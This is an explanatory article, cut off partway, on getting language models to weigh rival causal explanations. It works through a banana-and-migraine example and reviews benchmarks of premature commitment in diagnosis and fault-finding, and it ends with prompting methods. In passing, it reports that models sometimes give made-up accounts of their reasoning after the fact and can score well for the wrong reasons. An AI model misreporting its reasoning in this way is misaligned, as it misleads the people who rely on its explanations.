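# Training language models to reason with several competing causal models at once

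## What a causal model is, and what it means to hold several

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage one piece at a time. People ask them causal questions every day, such as why sales fell in March, whether a new medicine will help, or what happens to rents if the city builds more flats. The evidence often fits more than one explanation, but a typical reply contains an argument for only one. Researchers have tried to get language models to work with several explanations together through prompts, repeated sampling and further training. Judging that work requires a few ideas from statistics and the philosophy of science, starting with what counts as an explanation.

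### Two causal models that fit the same data

A causal model describes which things influence which, in enough detail to determine what would change if someone altered one of them. It is usually drawn with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In a chain of three variables, X → Y → Z, X causes Y and Y causes Z. In a fork, X ← Y → Z, Y causes both X and Z, and X has no influence on Z.

Setting a variable differs from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, on which the gas level and the igniter together determine the height of the flame. Someone who sees a low flame learns something about the gas. Pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match is an intervention, which sets the flame from outside so that its height no longer indicates anything about the gas. To work out the effects of an intervention, one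 replaces the equation that normally determines the flame's height with the chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. The change can then affect the meat on the grill but not the gas tap. A randomised drug trial is also an intervention, since a coin flip replaces whatever normally decides who takes the drug.

The same entry gives a numerical example of a fork. Cheryl has an occasional potassium deficiency that she cannot feel, which makes her likely to eat a banana on the way to work and to get a migraine. The deficiency occurs on 20 percent of days. The banana and the migraine each have probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on days without the deficiency. She therefore eats a banana on 26 percent of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). She has the deficiency on 9 in 13 of those banana days, so the probability of a migraine on a banana day is about 0.65, compared with about 0.12 on days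 without a banana.

Reversing one arrow gives a model in which bananas cause the deficiency and the deficiency causes the migraine. Suppose Cheryl eats a banana on 26 percent of days, and the deficiency follows with probability 9/13 when she does and 1/37 when she does not. If the probability of a migraine with or without the deficiency stays the same, every combination of banana, deficiency and migraine occurs exactly as often as before. The two models' predictions differ only when something other than Cheryl's ordinary habits, such as a coin toss each morning, decides whether she eats the banana.

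| Probability of a migraine | Fork | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| on days she happens to eat a banana | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| on days she happens not to | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| on days the coin makes her eat one | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| on days the coin makes her skip it | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Statisticians call the chain and the fork Markov equivalent. In both, X and Z are associated overall but independent among cases with the same value of Y. No other independence holds in either, so, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains, no set of independence tests on observed data can tell them apart. The reversed chain, Z → Y → X, belongs to the same equivalence class. According to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), even infinite data of the same kind would only identify the class. Data can still rule out models outside it. If X and Z both cause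 Y, they are unrelated overall but associated among cases with the same Y, and neither a chain nor a fork produces that pattern.

Information beyond the observed frequencies can sometimes distinguish the fork from the chain. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (2024) points out that knowing the order of events is enough. The deficiency comes before the banana in the fork and after it in the chain, so a blood test before breakfast would tell them apart, provided there are no hidden common causes. Assumptions about the form of the influence can also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the observed distribution fixes the direction of the arrows if the effects are linear and the random disturbances do not follow a bell curve, but this doesn't work for yes-or-no variables like Cheryl's. Background knowledge also makes the chain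 a poor guess here, whatever the frequencies, because bananas contain a good deal of potassium.

### Producing, weighing and reporting

Rival explanations are two or more causal models that fit the evidence so far but predict different results from an action or a further observation. The difference can change which action is best. In the encyclopedia's example, Cheryl gains one unit of enjoyment from a banana and loses twenty from a migraine. If the chain is right, eating the banana has an expected value of about −12 and skipping it about −2.4, so she should stop. If the fork is right, the values are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should keep eating bananas.

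To advise Cheryl well, a language model has to do three things. First, it has to produce both explanations. Second, it has to weigh them, recognising that her record of bananas, deficiencies and migraines favours neither, since both causal models gave that record the same probability, and that what is known about nutrition counts against the chain. Third, it has to say that it is still unclear whether giving up bananas would help her, and mention the coin toss as a discriminating test. A discriminating test is an experiment for which the competing causal models predict different results. A language model can do one of these things and fail at another. It may list two causes and then ignore the second, or weigh both in its reasoning and leave the doubt out of its answer.

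Answers can differ without offering rival causal explanations. Suppose Cheryl asks a chatbot, "I keep getting migraines on days when I eat a banana. Should I give them up?" The replies "Yes, bananas trigger your migraines" and "Cut them out, since they are what sets the attacks off" differ only in wording. The replies "Yes, a migraine costs you a whole day" and "No, a banana is worth the odd headache" disagree about what Cheryl should do, but both assume that bananas cause the attacks. Replies express rival causal models only when one says the banana causes the migraine, another says a deficiency causes both the migraine and the banana eating, and each predicts what skipping breakfast would do.

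Different causal models can also give the same answer. If Cheryl asks how likely a migraine is today, having eaten a banana as usual, the chain and the fork both yield 65 percent. Self-consistency is a common technique that samples several lines of reasoning for one question and returns the most frequent final answer. On Cheryl's question, samples from the two models would all agree, even though the models conflict on what she should do. The number of distinct phrasings or answers, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how many causal models a system has considered.

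### How a language model reasons, and how training changes it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, explains that the program computes the next token from the text so far, adds it to that text and runs again. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes in this way before its answer. It helps because each intermediate step becomes input for the steps that follow. For the same reason, an early sentence can influence everything after it, although experiments are needed to show how often models really commit to an explanation too early. The written reasoning is also not always a faithful record, and Johnson and colleagues cite work in which models made up plausible accounts of their reasoning after the fact.

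Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example outputs. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by another model, and adjust the language model's parameters so that each token of the example becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The language model learns to imitate the examples, whether they argue for one cause or compare two. It is harder to tell whether it has also learned to find the right two causes for an unfamiliar question, because an example contains the finished comparison but leaves out most of the search that led to it.

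Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not require example responses for the language model to copy. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, usually by comparing the final answer with a known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Two attempts that reach the same right answer earn the same reward, however different their reasoning. In Cheryl's case, a reward for correctly predicting migraines on ordinary days would score the chain and the fork equally. Johnson and colleagues worry more generally that, because training usually scores a model's outputs and not its reasoning, an answer can get a high score from a judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest asking the model to state its strategy along with its answer and rewarding only the correct combination. They also suggest training the choice of strategy first and its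 execution afterwards. The article does not test either proposal.

### The Brier score

Weighing explanations means assigning probabilities to them or to their predictions, and those probabilities need a scoring method that does not encourage people to misstate their beliefs. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), where he complained that forecasters were "playing the system" by choosing forecasts for their effect on the score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the version for yes-or-no events. The outcome is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the squared difference between this number and the stated probability. Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and a lower average is better.

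Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.3 and announces some probability q. With probability 0.3 it rains and her score is (1 − q)²; with probability 0.7 it stays dry and her score is q². Her expected score is

0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)².

The last term is zero only when q is 0.3. If she reports 0.3, her true belief, her expected penalty is 0.21. A noncommittal 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and a confident "no rain", the most likely outcome, raises it to 0.30. This makes the scoring rule proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Forecasting tournaments rely on such rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring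 rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

Older Brier scores can be twice the modern value because Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, giving a scale from 0 to 2. In his sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his scale. The actual forecasts scored a better 0.19 because they generally gave rain a higher probability on wet days than on dry ones.

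That comparison also shows why good calibration is not enough. Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. A constant forecast of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated over those ten days but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Poor calibration is still a fault. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained no more than half the time when the stated probability was 80 percent or higher, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

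A Brier score measures the accuracy of predictions, so it can distinguish causal models only where their predictions differ. On Cheryl's ordinary days, the chain and the fork will always have identical scores. But suppose a coin flip decides whether she eats a banana, and the fork is the true model. On the days when the coin makes her eat one, the fork's forecast of 0.26 has an expected score of 0.19, while the chain's forecast of 0.65 has an expected score of 0.34 (lower is better).

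### Why anyone wants several explanations

The classic argument for holding several explanations at once comes from the geologist Thomas Chamberlin's 1890 paper, *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*. Chamberlin wrote that a scientist who has thought of a satisfactory explanation soon feels a parent's affection for it. He notices the facts that fit, neglects those that do not, and pushes the theory and the facts to fit each other until the theory dominates his thinking. Treating the explanation as only a working hypothesis is an improvement, but he can grow attached to a hypothesis just as easily. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every tenable explanation from the start, so that the investigator is a parent to all of them and cannot favour one.

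Part of Chamberlin's case for holding several hypotheses applies to any system that gathers evidence, including a language model, whether or not it feels affection for its theories. Each hypothesis suggests observations that the others would not, so considering several makes an inquiry more thorough. Because the hypotheses conflict, the investigator also has to work out what evidence would distinguish them. Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, connect the method to a current dispute among statisticians over whether to test a null hypothesis or compare a set of candidate models.

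In Chamberlin's main example, the rival explanations could be combined. Some geologists held that rivers had cut the basins of the Great Lakes, some that glaciers had scooped them out, and others that the earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought all three were partly right and that the real problem was to measure how much each had contributed. A language model that split all its belief among the three single-cause explanations would leave out the answer he favoured, so it has to include the combination as a separate causal model.

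Chamberlin admitted drawbacks, one of which applies closely to language models. "We cannot put into words more than a single line of thought" at a time, he wrote, and people who think along several lines at once tend to fall silent. A chain of thought is a single sequence of words, so a language model that uses one to compare explanations has to take them in turn. He also warned that people who respond to every small piece of evidence may keep changing course when sticking to a second-best policy would have worked better.

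John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, turned Chamberlin's advice into a procedure in *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964). The scientist devises alternative hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the cycle with the hypotheses that survive. One of Platt's examples is the question of whether the two strands of DNA stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled the strands with isotopes of different density and found that they separate. Platt would ask of any theory, "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" He tells of a chemistry professor who explained why a certain bond was longer in one compound than in another, learned from a student that it was shorter, and explained that just as easily. A fluent language model can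 also explain opposite results with equal ease, so Platt's question is a useful check on its explanations.

Platt credited the method with the rapid progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics, but this historical claim is the weak part of his argument. A later article, *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, describes his wide influence, from ecology to psychology, along with severe criticism of his history and his idealised picture of the fields he favoured. The logic of exclusion still holds, but it does not suit every question. It works for Cheryl, where one coin-toss experiment can rule out the chain or the fork. It is much less useful for the Great Lakes, where no experiment would exclude any of the three causes and the dispute is about how much each contributes.

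Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that are hard to solve by calculation, for example because goals conflict or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. Some of these strategies, such as using a rule of thumb or a causal story about the situation, produce possible solutions. Others are used to manage those solutions, and include recognising what one does not know, imagining different ways a situation could unfold and seeking out other people's views. In one of their examples, a political consultant named Ron imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what could have caused the loss. Johnson and colleagues believe that current AI is weakest at managing possible solutions, and that improving this would make systems more reliable in unfamiliar settings, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

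The article covers conflicts between values as well as between causal models, and no experiment can settle many of the conflicts it discusses because they are about values. Its account of causal reasoning still closely matches Chamberlin's. It describes good reasoning as "evaluating and coordinating competing interpretations" rather than searching for one correct answer. The article offers an argument and a research programme, but no evidence that a system trained this way judges better. It does say that an evaluation seeking such evidence must examine the reasoning as well as the outcome.

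*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (Delaney, 2024), an essay for a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, objects to the whole aim. Delaney takes wisdom to be good intuition, which lets an experienced person see at once what a situation calls for. Intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify. He compares intuition to the network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that picks out promising moves at a glance, and careful reasoning to the separate search that works through their consequences. He argues that early systems of human-level general ability might have better intuitions than people and still not deserve blind trust. Developers should therefore first build systems that reason carefully in steps a human can check, and leave wise intuition until they have grounds for confidence in the systems.

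Part of this disagreement is about what "wisdom" means. In the judges' comments reprinted in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the philosopher David Manley argues that the sort of wisdom worth wanting depends on reasoning that others can follow. In that sense of the word, Delaney wants much the same thing as Johnson and colleagues. Another judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, liked the essay's challenge to the competition's premise but thought it should have discussed what one might give up by avoiding wise AI.

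The objection still imposes a real constraint. A language model that states two causal models, the weight it gives each and the observation that would separate them gives its reader something to check, unlike one that says the matter is complicated and then delivers a verdict. Delaney also asks that systems convey their actual reasoning truthfully, which the evidence of made-up explanations shows is difficult. Causal models have a practical advantage over other kinds of reasoning here, because people can test their predictions without knowing how the language model arrived at them, as Cheryl can by tossing her coin each morning and counting her migraines.

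## Testing whether a model settles on one explanation too early

A language model commits prematurely when it settles on one explanation while others still fit the available evidence. Giving Cheryl a single explanation for her migraines may be reasonable if she has already tossed her coin every morning for a year, because the results may have ruled out the others. A test for premature commitment therefore needs cases where the researcher knows which explanations fit the evidence at each point, and some record of what the model considered before it answered.

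Three failures can lead to the same one-sided reply. The model may never have produced the other explanation, it may have produced it and then dropped it, or it may have kept both and answered without collecting the evidence that would decide between them. The remedy depends on the failure, since a prompt that asks for more ideas only helps in the first case.

| Failure | In Cheryl's case | How to detect it |
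|---|---|---|
| Never produced | The reasoning never mentions a deficiency | Search the full reasoning, over repeated attempts, for the alternative |
| Produced and dropped | The model mentions a deficiency early on, then ignores it | Ask for the live candidates after each step and see which vanish while the evidence still allows them |
| Never tested | The model mentions both causes, then tells her to give up bananas without proposing the coin toss | Make more evidence available and record whether the model collects it before answering |

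All of these methods rely on what a model writes or does, so an explanation missing from the text may still have influenced the answer.

### A hidden causal model and a budget of experiments

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory for testing how language models investigate causes. In each episode, a crystal's properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. A program draws the causal model at random, so a language model cannot answer from memory. The language model receives a few records of past measurements and can then adjust one crystal, one property at a time, within a fixed budget. Finally, it sees all the properties of a second crystal except the frequency, which it must predict. Both crystals follow the same causal model.

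The adjustments are weaker than interventions in the strict sense. Setting the temperature changes only its baseline, and any property that influences temperature still does.

At every step the language model also fills in a form with the arrows it proposes and an equation for the frequency, so the researchers can score the prediction and the recovered causal model separately. They score the arrows with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows that the model reported). A perfect F1 score is 1.

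With six variables and no experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes but scored only 0.471 on arrows. Every arrow it reported was right (precision 1.0), but it missed about two thirds of the true arrows (recall 0.316). It could still predict well because the task requires only the direct causes of the frequency. Suppose temperature and pressure both affect the frequency. Anyone who can read both values can calculate the frequency without knowing whether temperature also affects pressure. The arrow from temperature to pressure matters only for predicting what would happen if someone changed the temperature.

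The gap between 92% accuracy and an arrow score of 0.471 is good evidence that a language model can predict correctly with an incomplete causal model. It is weaker evidence that the model settled on one explanation too early, because these tests did not allow experiments and its answers contained no false claims. When GPT-5.2-high could make up to 20 adjustments after seeing five records, its arrow score rose to 0.80, but its accuracy fell to 80%.

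The evidence of stopping too soon comes from a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. It could make up to 12 adjustments on problems with four variables and 16 on problems with five. Successful and failed runs both used only about half of these, so unused adjustments alone do not identify a failed run. But the final hypotheses from successful runs mostly agreed with the data the model had collected, while those from failed runs did not fit the model's own earlier measurements. When the model had to check its hypothesis against those measurements before answering, its accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 60%. This is a gain of about six problems out of the 50 in the main set, and a larger trial could well find a smaller effect.

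GPT-5-mini also chose its experiments poorly. When Yang and colleagues gave it the results of a well-chosen series of adjustments instead of letting it pick its own, its accuracy on four variables rose from 48% to 90%. But its arrow score fell from 0.79 to 0.73, so the better data helped it fit the equation for the frequency but didn't improve its causal model.

An appendix reports how many causal models a run's experiments had not ruled out, apparently as the average number of graphs those experiments could not tell apart. With four variables, the figure was 3.62 for GPT-5.2-high and 4.54 for GPT-5-mini, and with three variables it was 1.48 and 1.92. By this measure, the language models usually stopped before ruling out every rival graph. But GPT-5.2-high also got every arrow right on all 50 three-variable problems, which it could hardly have done by guessing among the remaining graphs.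 It presumably used information that the count leaves out, such as the exact form of the equations, so the count probably overstates how much was still in doubt.

CausaLab can detect when a language model commits to an explanation without testing it, but it cannot give credit for keeping rival explanations open. Its form has room for only one causal model, and its instructions require a definite equation before the final prediction. A language model that identified two possible causal graphs but could not choose between them could record this only in free-text notes, which earn no score. CausaLab's problems are also small and artificial, with three to seven variables and mostly linear equations.

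### Alternatives that never appear

Engineers who run large websites face a practical version of the same problem. A full disk on one machine may slow a checkout page several steps away. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models the alerts from two cloud systems in which the true fault was known, and a map of how the components depend on one another. The models had to list the three most likely faults. Each entry named a component, a type of fault and the path the fault had spread along, so each entry was a small causal model.

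The instructions required three entries, so the length of the list can't be used to tell whether a model really considered alternatives. The researchers noticed that models often added a second and third entry just to fill the list. They therefore had GPT-5 read 3,073 of the reasoning records and label them for 16 kinds of failure. The anchoring label applies when a model had the opportunity to explore but offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definitive cause. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled records, and agreement was very high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect).

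Anchoring was among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Records with this label were at least 15 percentage points less likely to have the correct fault location, the correct fault type, or both together. This is only an association, since a confusing incident could cause both the anchoring and the error. The label also combines two of the failures in the table above. It covers models that never think of an alternative, but the annotation guide also applies it to models that plan to check three services and check only the first. Anyone who reuses the labeling rule should record these cases separately.

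*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with simulated patients who have one to four conditions at once. A language model plays the doctor, asks up to 20 questions and names every condition it thinks the patient has. Although the diseases can coexist, the explanation that one disease causes all the symptoms competes with the explanation that two diseases cause them together. Chamberlin's lake basins raise the same issue, because he favoured a combination of causes. The benchmark scores the list of diagnoses, so it gives only indirect evidence about causal models.

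None of the six models tested named exactly the right set of diseases in more than 10% of consultations, even though they had been told that several might be present and not to stop at the first. The models ran with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before each question.

To test for anchoring, the researchers created 195 patients who each had two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 interviewed every patient twice, with a different one of the two diseases supplying the opening complaints each time. It named the opening disease 65% of the time and the other one 32% of the time. Most often, in 47% of consultations, it named the opening disease but not the other; it named both in only 17%. Because nothing else about the patient changed between interviews, this is stronger evidence of anchoring than a correlation would be.

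A doctor can miss a patient's second disease by not asking the question that would reveal it, or by hearing the answer and not drawing the conclusion. Kesmen and colleagues separated these two errors on a set of respiratory cases by giving the same evidence to different readers. The figures are for patients with two diseases.

| Evidence | Diagnoses found by GPT-5.6 | Diagnoses found by a simple statistical classifier |
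|---|---|---|
| Answers to GPT-5.6's own questions | 58% | 77% |
| The full record | 78% | 94% |

From the same answers, the classifier found many diagnoses that GPT-5.6 missed, so GPT-5.6 often had the evidence and failed to use it. The classifier did much better with the full record, so GPT-5.6 had also failed to ask for some useful evidence. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which had learned from thousands of cases made by the same generator. Stopping early had almost no effect on these results, because GPT-5.6 used all 20 questions in 334 of 336 consultations.

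In tests of four other models, a fresh copy of the model read the conversation so far after each question and listed the diagnoses that the conversation supported. The disease behind the opening complaint first appeared on the list after a median of four questions, and an equally severe second disease after eleven. The second disease never appeared in 46% of consultations, compared with 31% for the first. The fresh copy did not know what the doctor suspected, so the lag suggests that the doctor kept asking about its first idea.

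A hint can lead a model to name the second disease without changing how many diseases it considers. When the opening complaints included symptoms common to both diseases, GPT-5.6 named the second one in 51% of cases, up from 37%. The share of cases in which it named both rose from 27% to 32%, which could be chance. Much of the gain came from naming the second disease instead of the first.

### Alternatives that appear and then drop out

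The same turn-by-turn readings can also show when a diagnosis appears and is later dropped. Of the correct diagnoses that had appeared before the doctor stopped, 18% were missing from the reading at the stopping point. Some of this is noise, because a model may give different lists when asked the same question twice, and only 7% were also missing from every later reading. Dropping a correct diagnosis does happen, but in these consultations it seems less common than never considering it.

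Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, used a more sensitive measure. They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings and gave each model a list of ten possible diagnoses. The model saw one finding at a time, and after each it either waited for the next or gave a final answer. The researchers also used a copy of the conversation to measure the probability the model assigned to each diagnosis. They could therefore see the probability of the right diagnosis fall even if the model never mentioned it. The method cannot detect a failure to think of the right diagnosis, because the list includes it.

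In 318 of the cases, the researchers inserted a finding that pointed towards a wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version. The strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. The extra belief in the wrong diagnosis remained after all the genuine findings had arrived, so an early false lead can evidently displace the right explanation permanently.

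Another way to test whether a model seriously considers alternatives is to change the evidence and see whether its diagnosis changes. *MedEinst* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with counterfactual versions of medical cases, which expose errors that a score for the final answer would hide. The benchmark is named after the Einstellung effect, the habit of applying a familiar solution where it no longer fits. If the altered findings point to a different disease and the model repeats its original diagnosis, it has either overlooked the findings or explained them away. Reading its reasoning can show which. Explaining them away is more troubling, because the model has noticed the contrary evidence and reinterpreted it to fit the original diagnosis.

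Riddell and colleagues separately label a related fault, in which a model keeps a claim after a later result contradicts it. In one example, a model's explanation is that a database is discarding data, and it keeps that explanation after a check comes back normal. This fault was as strongly linked to wrong answers as anchoring was.

### Answering before the evidence is in

For each case, Feng and colleagues marked the first point at which the findings ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses. Three language models from different companies had to agree on this point independently, and people checked a sample. An answer given before this point is premature even if it is right, because another diagnosis is still possible.

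The nine models tested varied widely in how often they answered too early. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 99.1% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 24.6%. Turning on extended reasoning in seven of the models raised their rate of early answers to between 94.1% and 99.7%. Accuracy fell in six of the seven; for Qwen3.8-27B it dropped from 72.9% to 36.8%. These models seem to have used the longer reasoning to support one answer instead of considering alternatives.

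Rearranging the findings before the marked point also changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Which symptom happens to come first should not decide the diagnosis, but it easily can if the model answers after the first few.

The researchers tested whether answering too early caused the errors by blocking every answer before the marked point while the findings continued to arrive. In cases where a model had originally answered early, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. The models could often identify the right diagnosis, but had answered before they had enough evidence. The block is useful only as an experiment, because in practice nobody knows in advance when the evidence will be sufficient.

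Making a model wait did not help in CLIMB. In free conversation, GPT-5.6 stopped after a median of seven questions. When the researchers forced it to continue to 20, it averaged only 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two diseases, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. The result probably differs from the case reports because decisive findings arrive there whether or not the model looks for them, while in CLIMB the model has to ask. Extra questions then help only if they distinguish between possible diagnoses, and a model fixed on one disease can use 13 more questions on that disease alone.

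An independent check seems more promising than a delay. Feng and colleagues built a system in which a second call to the model reviews each proposed diagnosis, cites findings that favour it over its competitors and can veto it if something important is missing. The system also consults a library of findings that distinguish easily confused diseases. It raised accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 points across five models. In a trial on 200 cases, removing the reviewer lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9.0 points and removing the library lowered it by 9.0 to 14.5, so knowing which findings distinguish the diseases mattered more than the review.

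### Too many ideas, or no answer at all

A model can also fail by never settling on an explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in only 11.3% of the case reports, but in 59.8% it still hadn't answered when the findings ran out. A test that counted only premature answers would have made it look like one of the best models in the study. With the reviewer and library, the share of unanswered cases fell to 8.4%.

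A less obvious version of this fault is switching between explanations without finishing any. A model might suggest that bananas cause Cheryl's migraines, mention a deficiency, move on to poor sleep and return to bananas, without working out what any of these would predict. It would pass the anchoring rule because it named several alternatives. A better measure is the number of explanations it develops into a prediction or a check.

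Two of the labels in the cloud study come close to describing a model that wanders between ideas. One marks long or circular speculation in place of checking, and the other marks repeating the same plan without making progress. Repetition was as strongly linked to wrong answers as anchoring was. When a model alternated between reasoning and looking things up, records with heavy speculation were about one and a half times as likely as other records to contain the correct cause. When it had to write a full plan first, they were less than a quarter as likely to, but in most of those cases the run had also crashed or hit its step limit. Wandering between ideas may therefore do little harm as long as the model keeps collecting evidence.

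### Checking a current model

Newer systems have since overtaken most of the models in these studies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI compared six recent models with the standard it expects of its own employees, and none met it on any task. Epoch AI found that on research tasks the models tended to stay with their first attempts and with existing ideas, and preferred their own output to better work by people. This is consistent with premature commitment but does not identify the cause. A model that submits its first attempt may have generated no alternative, or may have generated one without trying it.

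Cheryl's record would make a simple first test, because the banana and deficiency explanations fit it equally well. The tester asks the same question many times and looks for the deficiency anywhere in the reasoning. If it never appears, the tester names it and asks the model to compare the two explanations. A model that then compares them well had failed only to generate the deficiency explanation, possibly because of diversity collapse, the loss of variety that can occur during training. If the deficiency appears in the reasoning but not in the advice, the tester can ask the model to list the explanations it still considers possible after each step, to find where the deficiency was dropped. Finally, the tester offers to supply the results of any experiment the model requests, and sees whether it requests the coin toss.

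The test also needs a version in which the coin-toss results are already in and clearly favour one explanation. Without it, a model that always lists two causes would get full marks. GPT-5.6 made a similar error in CLIMB, diagnosing two or more diseases in 42% of consultations with respiratory patients who had only one.

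## Asking for several explanations by prompt or by debate

The easiest way to get a second explanation from a language model is to ask for one. A new prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can only draw out explanations the model can already produce. If Cheryl's chatbot can already identify a potassium deficiency as a possible cause of both her migraines and her taste for bananas, she may only need to ask it a better question.

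### Four kinds of prompt

The simplest design is to prompt the model for several explanations before its answer, as in "Give three different accounts of what could be causing my migraines, then advise me." The explanations come first because a model that has already given its advice may pick explanations that support that advice.

A second design asks the model to consider the opposite case: "Assume bananas do not cause my migraines. What else would explain the record?" A stronger version gives each side to a separate instance of the model. A debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns the debater an answer to defend and requires it to find the opponent's strongest correct point, then either accept that point or say how far it applies.

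Other prompts ask for answers from different experts, such as "Reply first as a neurologist, then as a dietitian, then as a statistician." Each role is meant to bring out different knowledge. The statistician might notice that Cheryl's record is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. But the neurologist and the dietitian might both blame the banana, giving Cheryl the same causal model in different vocabulary.

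Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers in one response, each with a probability. A program can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." It presents the technique as a remedy for typicality bias, in which the people who rate responses during training prefer familiar text, so the trained model keeps returning the most typical answer. A probability of 0.35 for a joke can only describe how often the model would tell it, but for an explanation of Cheryl's migraines it could also mean the chance that the explanation is true, so the prompt has to define the number.

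Asking for probabilities may add little variety beyond asking for a full list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on simple questions with many correct answers, measuring coverage, the share of correct answers that appear in the model's list. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when the prompt just requested all answers and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt, which asks for probabilities. Llama 8B, a small open model, covered 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of the gap seems to come from where the instruction is placed. The original prompt apparently goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. A plain request placed there covered only 76.3% with GPT-4o and 83.0% with Llama 8B.

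### A template for causal questions

The prompt in *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to requesting rival causal models. CAMO searches for the causes of large-scale outcomes in simulations populated by language models, such as disorder on a food-delivery platform with simulated merchants, riders and customers. For every proposed link between two variables, the prompt requests competing explanations that "differ materially", each with its prerequisites, evidence and a support estimate between 0 and 1. A single explanation is allowed, so the model does not have to invent a rival.

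Here is the template filled in for the link between Cheryl's bananas and her migraines. The support figures are illustrative, and the last row is an addition to the template.

| | Bananas bring on the attacks | A deficiency causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | The deficiency follows the banana | The deficiency comes first and makes her want a banana |
| Evidence | More migraines on banana days | The same record, plus the potassium in bananas, which counts against the other explanation |
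| Support | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a migraine if a coin toss makes her skip the banana | 12% | 26% |

Without the last row, a model could fill in the template with two explanations that are worded differently but make the same predictions about what Cheryl will do. The prompt doesn't define the support estimate or require the estimates for a link to add up to 1. Not requiring them to add up to 1 makes sense where several causes can operate together, as in Chamberlin's lake basins, but then the estimates can't be treated as probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations.

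CAMO lists the explanations and then tests them. When the simulation's records leave the direction of some causal arrows open, the system ranks those arrows by importance and uncertainty. It then runs the simulation in pairs that differ only in the variable it sets, and revises its working account if the results contradict it. The prompt is one step in this procedure, so the performance of the whole system is weak evidence of what the prompt achieves alone.

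### Why repeated requests return the same idea

Instead of requesting a list, a user could ask the model the same question many times and collect the different replies. This is wasteful because each request starts with no record of the earlier replies. Suppose a chatbot names bananas as the cause 90 percent of the time and a deficiency 10 percent of the time. The chance that eight requests all miss the deficiency is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. If the deficiency comes up in only 1 percent of replies, it takes about 300 requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

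Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, measured this repetition on puzzles that give a few inputs and outputs and ask for the hidden rule. The model writes each hypothesis as a short computer program, and two hypotheses count as the same if their programs return the same outputs for the same inputs. On puzzles that GPT-4o-mini failed to solve, 8 requests produced an average of 2.92 distinct hypotheses, and 32 requests produced 7.89.

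Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, made the hypotheses more varied up to a point, but accuracy stopped improving at a temperature of 1.0. At 1.67 and above, many responses no longer contained a usable program. Restricting the choice to the more probable tokens fixed this problem, but the hypotheses were then hardly more varied than at 1.33.

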